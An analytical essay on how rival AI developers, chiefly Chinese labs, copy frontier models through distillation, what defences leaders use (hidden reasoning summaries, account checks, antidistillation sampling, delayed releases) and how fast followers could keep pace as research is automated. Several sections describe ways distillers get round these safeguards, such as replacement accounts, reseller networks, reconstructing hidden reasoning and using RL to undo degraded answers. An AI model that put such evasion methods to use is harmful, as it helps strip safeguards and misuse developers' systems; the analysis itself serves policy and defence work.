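Anthropic spent about $2 for every dollar it earned, MiniMax about $6 and Z.ai nearly $12. All three needed investors, but the two followers had much less revenue to show them.

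A late copy may not earn much either. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Rivals' newer models took four fifths of the lost share. The price of a given quality of output fell by about 70% a year. A follower that matches a model after 12 months therefore enters a market where the original has lost nearly all its share.

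How quickly a model loses share varies by use. In programming, a frontier model lost half its share in nine weeks, but in role-play that took seven months, and in translation its share did not decline. The market also grew so quickly that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so models probably keep large companies as customers for longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses value much more slowly, by roughly 40 to 50% a year. A follower might therefore accept a loss on a copy to learn how to build the next model.

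The ratio and the budget determine how close a follower can afford to stay. A follower 12 months behind is copying a model that the leader paid for a year ago, when it was spending less. If the leader's spending triples each year, the ratios in the first example imply that staying three months behind costs 57% of the leader's current spending, staying 12 months behind costs 15%, and staying 24 months behind costs 3%.

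Suppose a follower can just afford to be 12 months behind the leader, and its budget doubles each year while the leader's triples. After three years, its budget is about 4% of the leader's, enough for a lag of about 21 months, even though the ratio at each lag hasn't changed. To stay 12 months behind, the follower would have to cut its ratio at that lag from 0.44 to about 0.13.

These percentages are too high for today's best followers. With a research compute bill about 4% the size of OpenAI's, Z.ai would be nearly two years behind in this example, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. If experiments shrink along with the final run, that would explain part of the difference, and OpenAI's spending on projects that no follower needed to copy may explain more. Both make copying cheaper than in the example, but neither protects a follower whose budget keeps growing more slowly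 than the leader's. A company inside a large group, such as Alibaba, could keep paying for longer than an independent one such as Z.ai.

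## What a leader can do to stop copying, and at what price

A leader can hold its followers back without waiting for rising costs to do so. It can limit what its models reveal, who can use them, when they go on sale and what its staff tell outsiders. Each of these measures reduces its sales, slows its research or lowers the quality of what customers get.

### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are especially useful to a follower, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show customers only summaries of them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary can obscure key steps or introduce errors. Customers then find it harder to check an answer.

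Summaries also protect less than they seem to. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned small models on rough reconstructions of a teacher's reasoning, made from its summaries and answers. With an open teacher, the student at first did worse than one trained on the full traces, but the difference almost disappeared after both students went through RL. Results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers were similar. A reconstruction that differs from the hidden trace still works if it helps the student solve some problems it couldn't solve before, because RL then makes the student solve them more reliably. The students had no more than 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

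Anthropic has since introduced stronger safeguards. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), early evidence suggests that they have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. One safeguard stops developers from editing earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning. It applies to new accounts on several models and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic accepts that such editing has legitimate uses, so some honest customers have to change their software.

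Whether the true figure is 90% or 99% matters a lot. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, MiniMax's campaign would have collected 130 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 13 billion, more than three times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, while a 99% cut would leave 1.3 billion, about a third of what DeepSeek used. Only Anthropic can check the figures. A follower that gets less from Claude can also try other companies' models.

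### Checking accounts and spotting bulk collection

Regional limits and identity checks block the most direct way to get a model's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types of account that fraudsters exploited most.

Turning distillers away costs very little. At $15 per million tokens and 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have brought in about $4.3 million, roughly a thousandth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic loses more by giving up ordinary Chinese customers, and students and small firms elsewhere have to do more to prove who they are.

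Banning accounts doesn't work well on its own. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that followers can buy conversations from third parties. This is harder to stop, because the people who had those conversations may have been ordinary customers.

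Developers can also look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, but Javaheri and colleagues think current systems mostly recognise campaigns in hindsight. They see real-time detection across accounts as a promising defence, partly because it could also catch a rival that uses the developer's model to grade its own model's answers.

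Distillers are hard to block because honest customers vastly outnumber them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. The company can't block all of these accounts, so it has to wait for stronger evidence, which lets more distillers through.

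### Answers that make poor training data

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this when they are highly confident a request is malicious, and without telling the user. A distiller that loses an account knows it needs another, but one that gets slightly worse answers may waste a training run on them. The agencies also say that Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers without warning.

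Researchers have tried to make answers that are good for readers and bad for students. The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It changes the score that the teacher gives each possible next word:

score = log p / T + λ × (log s′ − log s) / ε

Here p is the teacher's probability for the word and T is the temperature. A small model stands in for the unknown student and gives the word a probability of s. The defender changes a copy of this model by an amount ε to make it slightly worse at some task, and the copy gives the word a probability of s′. If s′ is higher than s, training on the word tends to make a student worse too, so the word gets a bonus. The setting λ controls how large the bonuses are.

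In the earlier vet example, the teacher gave "cat" a probability of 11.9%. If "cat" got a bonus of 1 and the other words got none, its probability would rise to about 27%. The teacher would still usually write "dog", but the student would learn from more of the unlikely words.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher on mathematics problems. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems, while the student did worse after training on its traces than before. When they instead made the teacher's word choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before its traces harmed the student as much.

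That is a much better trade, but it still gives up a lot. At a weaker setting, with the teacher at 82%, a sample solution was readable apart from occasional slips, such as calling the person in the problem "Stingy Betty". At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated many times and an apology for being unable to help, though the final answer was right. At 28%, the sample was mostly gibberish.

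Later work tries to reduce this damage. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines the goal as lowering the student's accuracy by more than a large margin, δ, while lowering the teacher's by no more than a small one, ε. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher's score on a mathematics test fell only from 53.8% to 50.4%, while students got substantially worse. But this method alters the teacher's probabilities, which closed developers already keep from customers.

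Hartman and colleagues delete sentences from a finished trace, starting with those in which the model plans or checks its work, but leave the final answer unchanged. They warn that followers can filter out visibly damaged traces, so a good defence has to be hard to notice. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, build the protection into a small add-on trained in advance, so they don't have to run a stand-in model for every word. They also found that antidistillation sampling sometimes gives a right answer with incoherent reasoning, so the drop in the teacher's accuracy understates what users lose. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the style of answers only for suspicious requests, so ordinary customers get normal answers if the company can tell which requests are suspicious.

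Further training by the follower may undo much of this protection. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After RL, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and they did better than a model trained with RL alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and no company could sell a teacher with an 86% loss in performance. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

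This fits Nathan Lambert and Beren Millidge's argument that outputs mainly give a model a starting point for RL. The experiment used a student with only half a billion parameters, and newer methods may hold up better. But a defence tested only straight after fine-tuning may do little against a follower that then uses RL.

### Holding back the strongest models

A leader can protect a model's outputs completely by not selling the model. Anthropic has both delayed and restricted access. It first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the public had to wait until June for Fable 5. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to the company's announcement. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

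These restrictions make sense for safety because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. If Anthropic mainly wanted to stop copying, it would restrict programming and tool use, the skills that distillers targeted most, but it sells those to everyone. Safety restrictions can still prevent some copying. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions foiled a rival's attempt to copy its hacking skills. The refusals also leave security researchers without Fable's help on those questions.

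The motives for delaying a release also overlap. Anthropic presents distillation itself as a safety problem, because developers have released distilled models without comparable safeguards. It says Z.ai distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. Whatever the reason for a delay, the company's own researchers can use the model in the meantime.

The public waited an estimated 3.7 months for Fable 5, which would delay a prepared follower's collection of outputs by the same amount. If the follower could make no progress without the newest outputs, it would fall 3.7 months further behind. But a delay can't set a follower back more than losing the outputs entirely would, which is a little over three months in the earlier example where outputs double its effective compute.

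The actual loss is probably well below that, because the follower still has older outputs and other teachers. Lambert thinks strong open-weight models remove much of the need for Claude or GPT as teachers, and may be easier to learn from (*How distillation is used today*). The loss would be largest for new skills that no other available model has.

Delaying a release is expensive when rivals keep releasing models. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks. If a model lost value at that rate from the day it was ready, a 16-week delay would lose about 60% of the revenue share it could have had over its lifetime. This estimate is too high for a model with no equals, which loses value only once rivals get close, and a company can recover some of the money by selling to selected customers during the delay. Even so, few companies could afford to wait that long with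 every model.

### Keeping ideas inside the company

None of these measures stops ideas from leaving through departing staff, conversations or papers. A company can limit who knows about each project, but if this slows it by a tenth, as Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed, it loses 1.2 months of progress each year. Secrecy then extends its lead only if followers lose more than that. This is plausible for a follower that depends heavily on leaks, but less likely for another leading company with good ideas of its own.

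Publishing less is a smaller sacrifice, but the leading American companies have little left to gain from it because they have already stopped describing how they train their best models. Going further could put off researchers who want credit for their work. If followers responded by publishing less too, leaders would also lose access to ideas such as DeepSeek's.

Companies may gain more by sharing information about distillers. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Some of those companies had seen the same people on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify who was behind the distillation campaigns. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend more such sharing because distillers spread their requests over several providers so that none sees the whole campaign.

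Eric von Hippel's rule for trading know-how suggests that companies could keep sharing ways to recognise fraudulent accounts, because the knowledge is useful to all of them and none gains much from being the only one to have it. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since companies may have to exchange information about customers, including some they suspect wrongly.

### American law and policy in December 2026

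American law doesn't clearly forbid training on another company's outputs. The companies' own terms of use are the rules that most obviously apply, and they generally ban using a model to build a competing one. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written in May, Lambert says companies have mostly not enforced these terms. He knew of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a company had restricted a business customer under them. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

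Just Security considers two kinds of criminal charge. Prosecutors could treat a model's outputs as trade secrets, but text that a company sells to customers may not qualify. Computer fraud law may fit better, because distillers used false accounts to get around restrictions. Either way, an American court would struggle to reach defendants in China.

So far the government has mostly issued warnings:

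- The White House issued its memo on distillation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a complaint by White House official Michael Kratsios that the practice can strip out a model's safeguards.
- The State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.
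- By May, a bill on distillation had left a committee in Congress, and legislators were questioning American companies that build on Chinese models.
- The September advisory told companies how to defend themselves, but it is advice and not law.

Lawfare questioned whether the White House plan would deter Chinese developers. Just Security calls for stronger penalties, because a company that distils successfully now faces almost no consequences. It proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, then imposing financial sanctions in stages if they keep distilling. But the United States put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, and the agencies say that by mid-2026 the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The list mainly limits what a company can buy from America, such as chips, so it may slow a company down without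 stopping it from distilling.

Sanctions could also provoke retaliation. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, and Chinese limits on critical mineral exports would hurt most, according to Just Security. American developers also face accusations of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet.

Lambert objects mainly to the term "distillation attack", because it confuses a standard technique with abusive access. He accepts that companies should stop people from using false identities or tricking a model into revealing its reasoning, but he would call such behavior abuse or jailbreaking. Researchers and small companies routinely use distillation. His own Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. He fears that badly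 drafted rules could make it legally risky to use Chinese open models at all. American academics and small companies would then lose models that would take at least six months to replace, while Chinese developers would probably carry on distilling.

Lambert has a stake in this, since he builds open models, but the distinction is sound. SCSP, which wants tougher action against China, also says the developer's having permission is what matters. But a company can use an honest account in its own name and still break the terms of use, so lawmakers would have to decide whether breaking them is enough. A law against fraudulent access would cover the campaigns that Anthropic described without making the technique itself suspect.

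Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, suggests that letting some distillation continue might keep Chinese developers behind, because if they rely on the outputs of American models, they may never learn to do without them. He accepts, though, that a hard-working follower can overtake the leader. The approach would work only if followers stopped doing their own research, and Z.ai and MiniMax spend heavily on research, which suggests that they haven't.

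### The leader's dilemma

A leader pays for its lead partly by selling the outputs that its rivals train on. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue covered a little under half of its spending. Without sales, it would have needed nearly twice as much money from investors or savings to cover the same spending, and it would have had no customers to point to when raising that money.

The formula from the compute view shows when leaders could extend their lead by no longer selling. The follower's lag depends on R / k, where R is the leader's advantage in compute and k is how much copying multiplies the follower's effective compute. Suppose k is 2, entirely because followers copy the leaders' outputs. If every leader stopped selling, k would fall to 1, and their lead would grow as long as they could still afford more than half of their current compute.

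If only one leader stopped selling its models, followers could train on the others' outputs, and k would hardly change. The leader that stopped would lose compute and fall behind the rivals that kept selling. Each leader therefore has good reason to sell, even if stopping together would put them all further ahead of their followers.

By hiding a model's reasoning and improving detection, a company can keep most of its revenue while giving away less. If Anthropic's figures hold up, a company can cut off most of what distillers take while still selling access to the model. Withholding a model becomes more attractive when it is worth more to the leader's own researchers than to its customers, which could happen as AI takes over more of the research.

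## Whether automated research outpaces copying

A leader that keeps its best AI systems for its own research gives up sales for faster progress. This is worthwhile only if followers can't copy the extra progress about as fast as the leader makes it. Two models published in 2026, one of rival AI programmes and one of rival economies, help show when followers could copy that fast.

### A follower that learns from the gap

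Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a country that pauses its AI development would stay ahead of a rival that carries on. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the follower two sources of progress:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The diffusion rate, δ, is the fraction of the capability gap that copying through all channels closes each month. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models get better at helping.

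The capability index runs from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if American developers halted. Gan chose the follower's numbers to reproduce both estimates. This gives a δ of about 0.106, which means that copying closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. At the start, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

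The estimate of how much a follower copied depends on the difference between six and 12 months. If both sides moved at the same steady speed, a follower that learned nothing from the leader would cover a six-month lead in six months. A follower that copies takes longer, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. The more it slows down, the more it must have relied on copying. In a simplified version with steady speeds, Gan calculates what a 12-month catch-up implies for different lags. The last column follows from the same formula.

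| Lag before the leader halts | Share of progress from copying | Gap closed by copying each month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 58% | 7% |

All three lags are within the AI Futures Project's range, so δ could easily be half or twice Gan's figure. The lag and the catch-up time are both the group's own estimates, not measurements of copying. They come from a post of tentative proposals that took the group about a week, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

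The numbers also imply that the follower is very bad at research. At the same capability and date, its own research moves at 13% of the leader's pace, which is the pace the model would predict with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Yet Epoch AI's comparison put two of the smaller Chinese companies at about a tenth of a leader's compute, and Parrack's estimate for a larger one was more than a quarter.

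If a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and used it as productively, keeping a six-month lag would require a δ of only about 0.07, and copying would supply about 55% of its progress. With Parrack's ratio, δ would be about 0.03 and copying would supply a quarter. The follower would then catch a halted leader in about seven months rather than 12. Either the AI Futures Project overestimates how much Chinese developers depend on American work, or those developers get much less research out of their chips than American developers do.

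### What happens when the leader speeds up

Gan uses the model mainly to study pauses, but it can also describe a race in which nobody pauses. Solving the equations month by month gives these results:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
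| 18 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.9 months |

The capability gap grows elevenfold while the time lag gets shorter. In month 18, the leader's AI surpasses human scientists in every field, while the follower's AI is about a third of the way from automating engineering to that level. An observer who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

A simpler case explains why. Suppose the leader's capability grows exponentially at a rate r per month, and the follower does no research of its own. The follower eventually settles at a constant fraction, f, of the leader's level. It then grows at the rate r too, and all of that growth comes from copying, so:

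r × f = δ × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives δ / (δ + r). The rest of the leader's level is the gap:

gap as a share of the leader's level = r / (δ + r)

The lag is the time since the leader was at the fraction f of its present level:

lag = ln(1 + r/δ) / r

The table applies these formulas with Gan's δ, which is 0.1063 before rounding.

| Leader's capability doubles every | Gap, as a share of the leader's level | Leader's level divided by follower's | Lag |
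|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 35% | 1.5 | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 52% | 2.1 | 6.4 months |
| 3 months | 68% | 3.2 | 5.0 months |
| 1 month | 87% | 7.5 | 2.9 months |

As in the earlier example of a leader that doubled its pace, a wider gap gives the follower more to copy each month. Here the follower speeds up enough to reach the leader's old levels sooner, but still ends up further below the leader.

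The shorter lag depends on how we measure capability. Exponential growth suits a quantity such as effective compute, but on the ECI the frontier has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year. If copying closes 10.6% of a gap in ECI points each month, a follower that only copies settles at a lag of 1/δ, or 9.4 months, whatever the leader's speed. Doubling that speed doubles the gap. Nobody knows whether copying closes a constant share of the gap on either scale, or on any other. The gap widens on both scales, so that result is more reliable than the shorter lag.

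### How fast copying would have to become

A follower could avoid falling further behind if copying sped up along with the leader. The gap grows each month by the leader's progress, v, and shrinks by δ times the gap. If δ is always k times v, then:

monthly change in gap = v × (1 − k × gap)

The gap approaches 1/k and stays there, however fast the leader advances. It keeps shrinking as a share of the leader's growing capability.

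If δ, the rate at which a follower closes the gap, rose in proportion to the leader's pace, the gap in Gan's scenario would stay below 0.12, compared with 0.64 when δ stays fixed. But the leader's pace rises 28-fold in 18 months, so δ would have to rise from 0.106 to about 3 a month. At that rate, a follower would close 95% of the gap within a month if the leader stopped, and would trail by about ten days if the leader kept moving.

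Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, though improvements made after the main training run take much less time. They think AI might shorten these delays.

Suppose a follower could copy everything perfectly but always finished three months after the leader. If the leader's capability doubled every three months, the follower would be at half its level. If it doubled every month, the follower would be at one eighth, almost exactly the same level as the slow copier in the table. At that speed, knowing all the leader's secrets wouldn't help much unless the follower could also train faster.

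A follower's own research helps more. If it supplies a fraction s of the leader's monthly progress, the gap in the table shrinks by that fraction. Under Parrack's square-root rule, s is about 0.32 for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good AI tools. With a three-month doubling time, its gap would be 47% instead of 68%. A follower with worse tools would have a smaller s, and one with few chips to run automated researchers on might not get much use out of good ones.

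### When the gap feeds itself

In Gan's model, the leader's pace doesn't depend on how far behind the follower is. In Sytsma's model for RAND, a gap between two economies can cause further widening. The model tracks gaps in AI quality, how widely AI is deployed, hardware and, in some versions, ordinary capital. All are measured in logarithms, so a constant gap means the leader stays ahead by a constant factor.

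When chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations determine whether the lead lasts. After the leader's initial advantages have faded, they are:

yearly change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × deployment gap

The parameter λₓ is negative when knowledge spreads to the follower faster than the leader can build on its advantage, and positive when the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than its knowledge spreads. λ_z is the equivalent for deployment, and Sytsma assumes that it is always negative. β measures how much a developer learns from wider use of its AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

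Both gaps close only if two conditions hold:

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓ × λ_z > β × ρ

The second condition compares the forces that close the gaps with the loop that widens them. With λₓ = −0.14, the quality gap would halve in five years if nothing else affected it. If λ_z = −0.20, the product λₓλ_z is 0.028. When β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. When both are 0.2, βρ is 0.04 and the lead grows without limit, even though each gap would close on its own.

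A shortage of chips limits deployment, which can help the follower. But the leader can take a reinvestment route to dominance by spending its extra income on more chips, deploying more AI and learning from that deployment. If μ measures how strongly higher income raises hardware investment, and λ_h how quickly a hardware gap closes, the lead grows when β × μ exceeds λₓ × (λ_h + μ).

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random sets of parameters and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The diffusion parameter, λₓ, ranged from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, with every value equally likely. The low end reflects how quickly ordinary research goes out of date, typically about 15% a year. The high end assumes that automation makes AI software progress four times as fast, that half of this affects the quality of the leader's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up doesn't spread. The table shows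 the percentage of simulations with each outcome.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | Leader's income 100 times higher by year 20, fast investment | Same, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

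A longer head start hardly changes whether the follower catches up, but it makes the bad outcomes worse. λₓ was positive in 96% of the cases with a hundredfold difference, and in those cases the leader took about ten years on average to reach that difference. Reinvestment in hardware drove nearly all of the remaining cases, which took longer.

The high share of runaway leads mostly reflects the ranges Sytsma chose. Five eighths of the range for λₓ is positive, and the model always diverges when λₓ is positive. The ranges for β and ρ run from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while λₓ × λ_z can't exceed 0.108 when λₓ and λ_z are both negative. The simulations therefore show that a runaway lead is possible under many assumptions, but not that it has a 75 or 80% chance of happening.

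The two models also use different rates for the spread of knowledge. Gan's δ corresponds to about 1.28 a year, more than four times the fastest rate Sytsma tried. With λₓ at −0.30 and the other parameters drawn from Sytsma's ranges, about 25% of cases meet the condition for convergence when chips are plentiful. Replacing Sytsma's diffusion rates with Gan's raises the share to about 63%.

Part of the disagreement is about what spreads. A Chinese developer can copy a training method within months, but a whole economy may need years to use AI equally well. So Gan's rate is the better starting point for a race between developers, and Sytsma's for the economic lead that might follow.

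Sytsma also assumes that the diffusion rate stays the same however wide the gap becomes. If followers tried harder or found more to copy as they fell behind, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would stop growing at a very large but finite size.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

Both models need a figure for how much AI speeds up a leader's research, and the best available is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared its progress since October 2025 with that from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

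Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the drop could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The lower figure doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's rivals.

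Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so research that requires judgement may have sped up less.

Anthropic's rules set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra argues that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

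Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They forecast that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, and this would hold even if progress merely continued at its recent pace. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

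Their surprise is a reason to treat all such forecasts with care, including Gan's scenario, which takes its 18-month figure from the same group's August post. When Gan doubled that figure to 36 months and refitted the model, the diffusion rate δ rose only from 10.6% to 11.2% a month.

If a leader's capability used to double every 12 months and now doubles every six, the formulas put the gap at 52% of the leader's level, up from 35%, while the lag shrinks by about a month. So we might see a steady lag in 2026 even if Anthropic's research has doubled in speed and copying hasn't changed. The wider gap between American and Chinese models in December may be an early sign of such a speedup.

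### Which way the diffusion rate moves

These calculations hold δ fixed, but automating research would change how knowledge spreads. Nobody has measured δ before and after automation, so we have to infer from what we know about each channel whether it would rise or fall.

If AI speeds up research, staff who change jobs or talk to friends should pass on a smaller share of what a leader knows, because a person can explain only so much. Suppose a leader makes ten useful discoveries a month and four of them reach a follower through people. If AI raises the number to 100 a month and people still pass on four, the share falls from 40% to 4%.

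If people now account for a third of δ, losing that part would lower δ to about 0.07. With a leader whose capability doubles every three months, the gap would widen from 68% to 77%, and the lag would grow from 5.0 to 6.3 months. The change is modest because a follower that is further behind has more to copy through the remaining channels.

Followers may also learn less from the leader's outputs, even if the delay before release doesn't grow. If capability doubles every 12 months, a model released after a delay like Fable 5's estimated 3.7 months has about 81% of the capability the leader has by then. If capability doubles every three months, it has about 43%, so a follower that trains on the public model is learning from a much weaker model than the one the leader uses.

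Companies also have more reason to keep results to themselves, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. A description of what made AI research faster may let a competitor speed up everything else it does, whereas a similar description in past technologies would have been of limited use.

However, a follower's AI can read every paper, study the code of open models and run replications continuously. METR's evidence that AI speeds up work comes mainly from well-specified tasks. Reproducing a known result is such a task, because the follower knows what score to aim for. AI may therefore help copiers at least as much as it helps inventors. It could also replace some of the experts a follower needs to interpret leaks but struggles to hire. A follower can get this help from its own models or, where it has access, from the leader's.

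How much this raises δ depends on how long the steps that AI can't shorten take. Suppose a follower takes one month to learn of an advance, two months to work out how to use it and three months to train a new model. If AI makes the middle step ten times as fast, the total falls from 6 months to 4.2, and copying becomes about 1.4 times as fast. If the advance needs only further training of an existing model, which takes two weeks instead of three months, the total falls from 3.5 months to 1.7, and copying becomes about twice as fast. AI should therefore speed up the copying of methods used late in training more than the copying of methods that need a new pretraining run.

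A smooth rate of copying doesn't describe theft, because a stolen training recipe might close most of the gap at once. But when progress is fast, stolen knowledge soon goes out of date. Suppose theft brings a follower level with a leader whose capability doubles every three months, and the follower then goes back to ordinary copying. After three months it is 44% below the leader, and after six months it is 59% below, most of the way back to the gap it had before the theft.

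A stolen model that does research would speed up the follower's own work. But the theft would provide only the algorithms, and the follower would still need chips to run the model. Davidson and colleagues argue that rapid progress from better software alone concentrates power in whoever owns both AI chips and algorithms.

δ could rise or fall by a factor of about two. It seems unlikely to rise much more than that while training and access to chips limit the follower. A leader whose research became only twice as fast might therefore gain little, since copying could speed up almost as much. If its research became ten times as fast, copying almost certainly wouldn't keep up, and the gap would widen until the leader slowed down.

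### How long a wide gap could last

The leader's research might slow down whatever its followers do. Davidson and colleagues ask whether automated research on AI software would keep accelerating by itself. It would if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. They estimate that each doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so they put the odds of continued acceleration at about even. They leave out human obstacles such as regulation. If the true figure is below 1, automation would speed up the leader only temporarily, and the gap would narrow again as the leader's growth rate fell.

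Software improvements also have limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that they could multiply effective compute by about ten trillion before reaching those limits, which is roughly four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A leader that reached those limits first would have to wait for better chips. Copying alone would then halve the gap every six and a half months at Gan's diffusion rate, so a follower that started 68% below the leader would need about 18 months to get within 10%.

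Progress would next depend on AI that designs better chips and on robots that build more of them. These steps involve more countries and are slower, since making a large stock of new chips takes many months and building a factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect a software boom to start in the United States, but think one involving the whole supply chain might favour places with a strong industrial base, such as China. A lead in software would then matter less than the ability to build factories, unless the leader had already used its 18 months to secure an advantage that followers couldn't copy.
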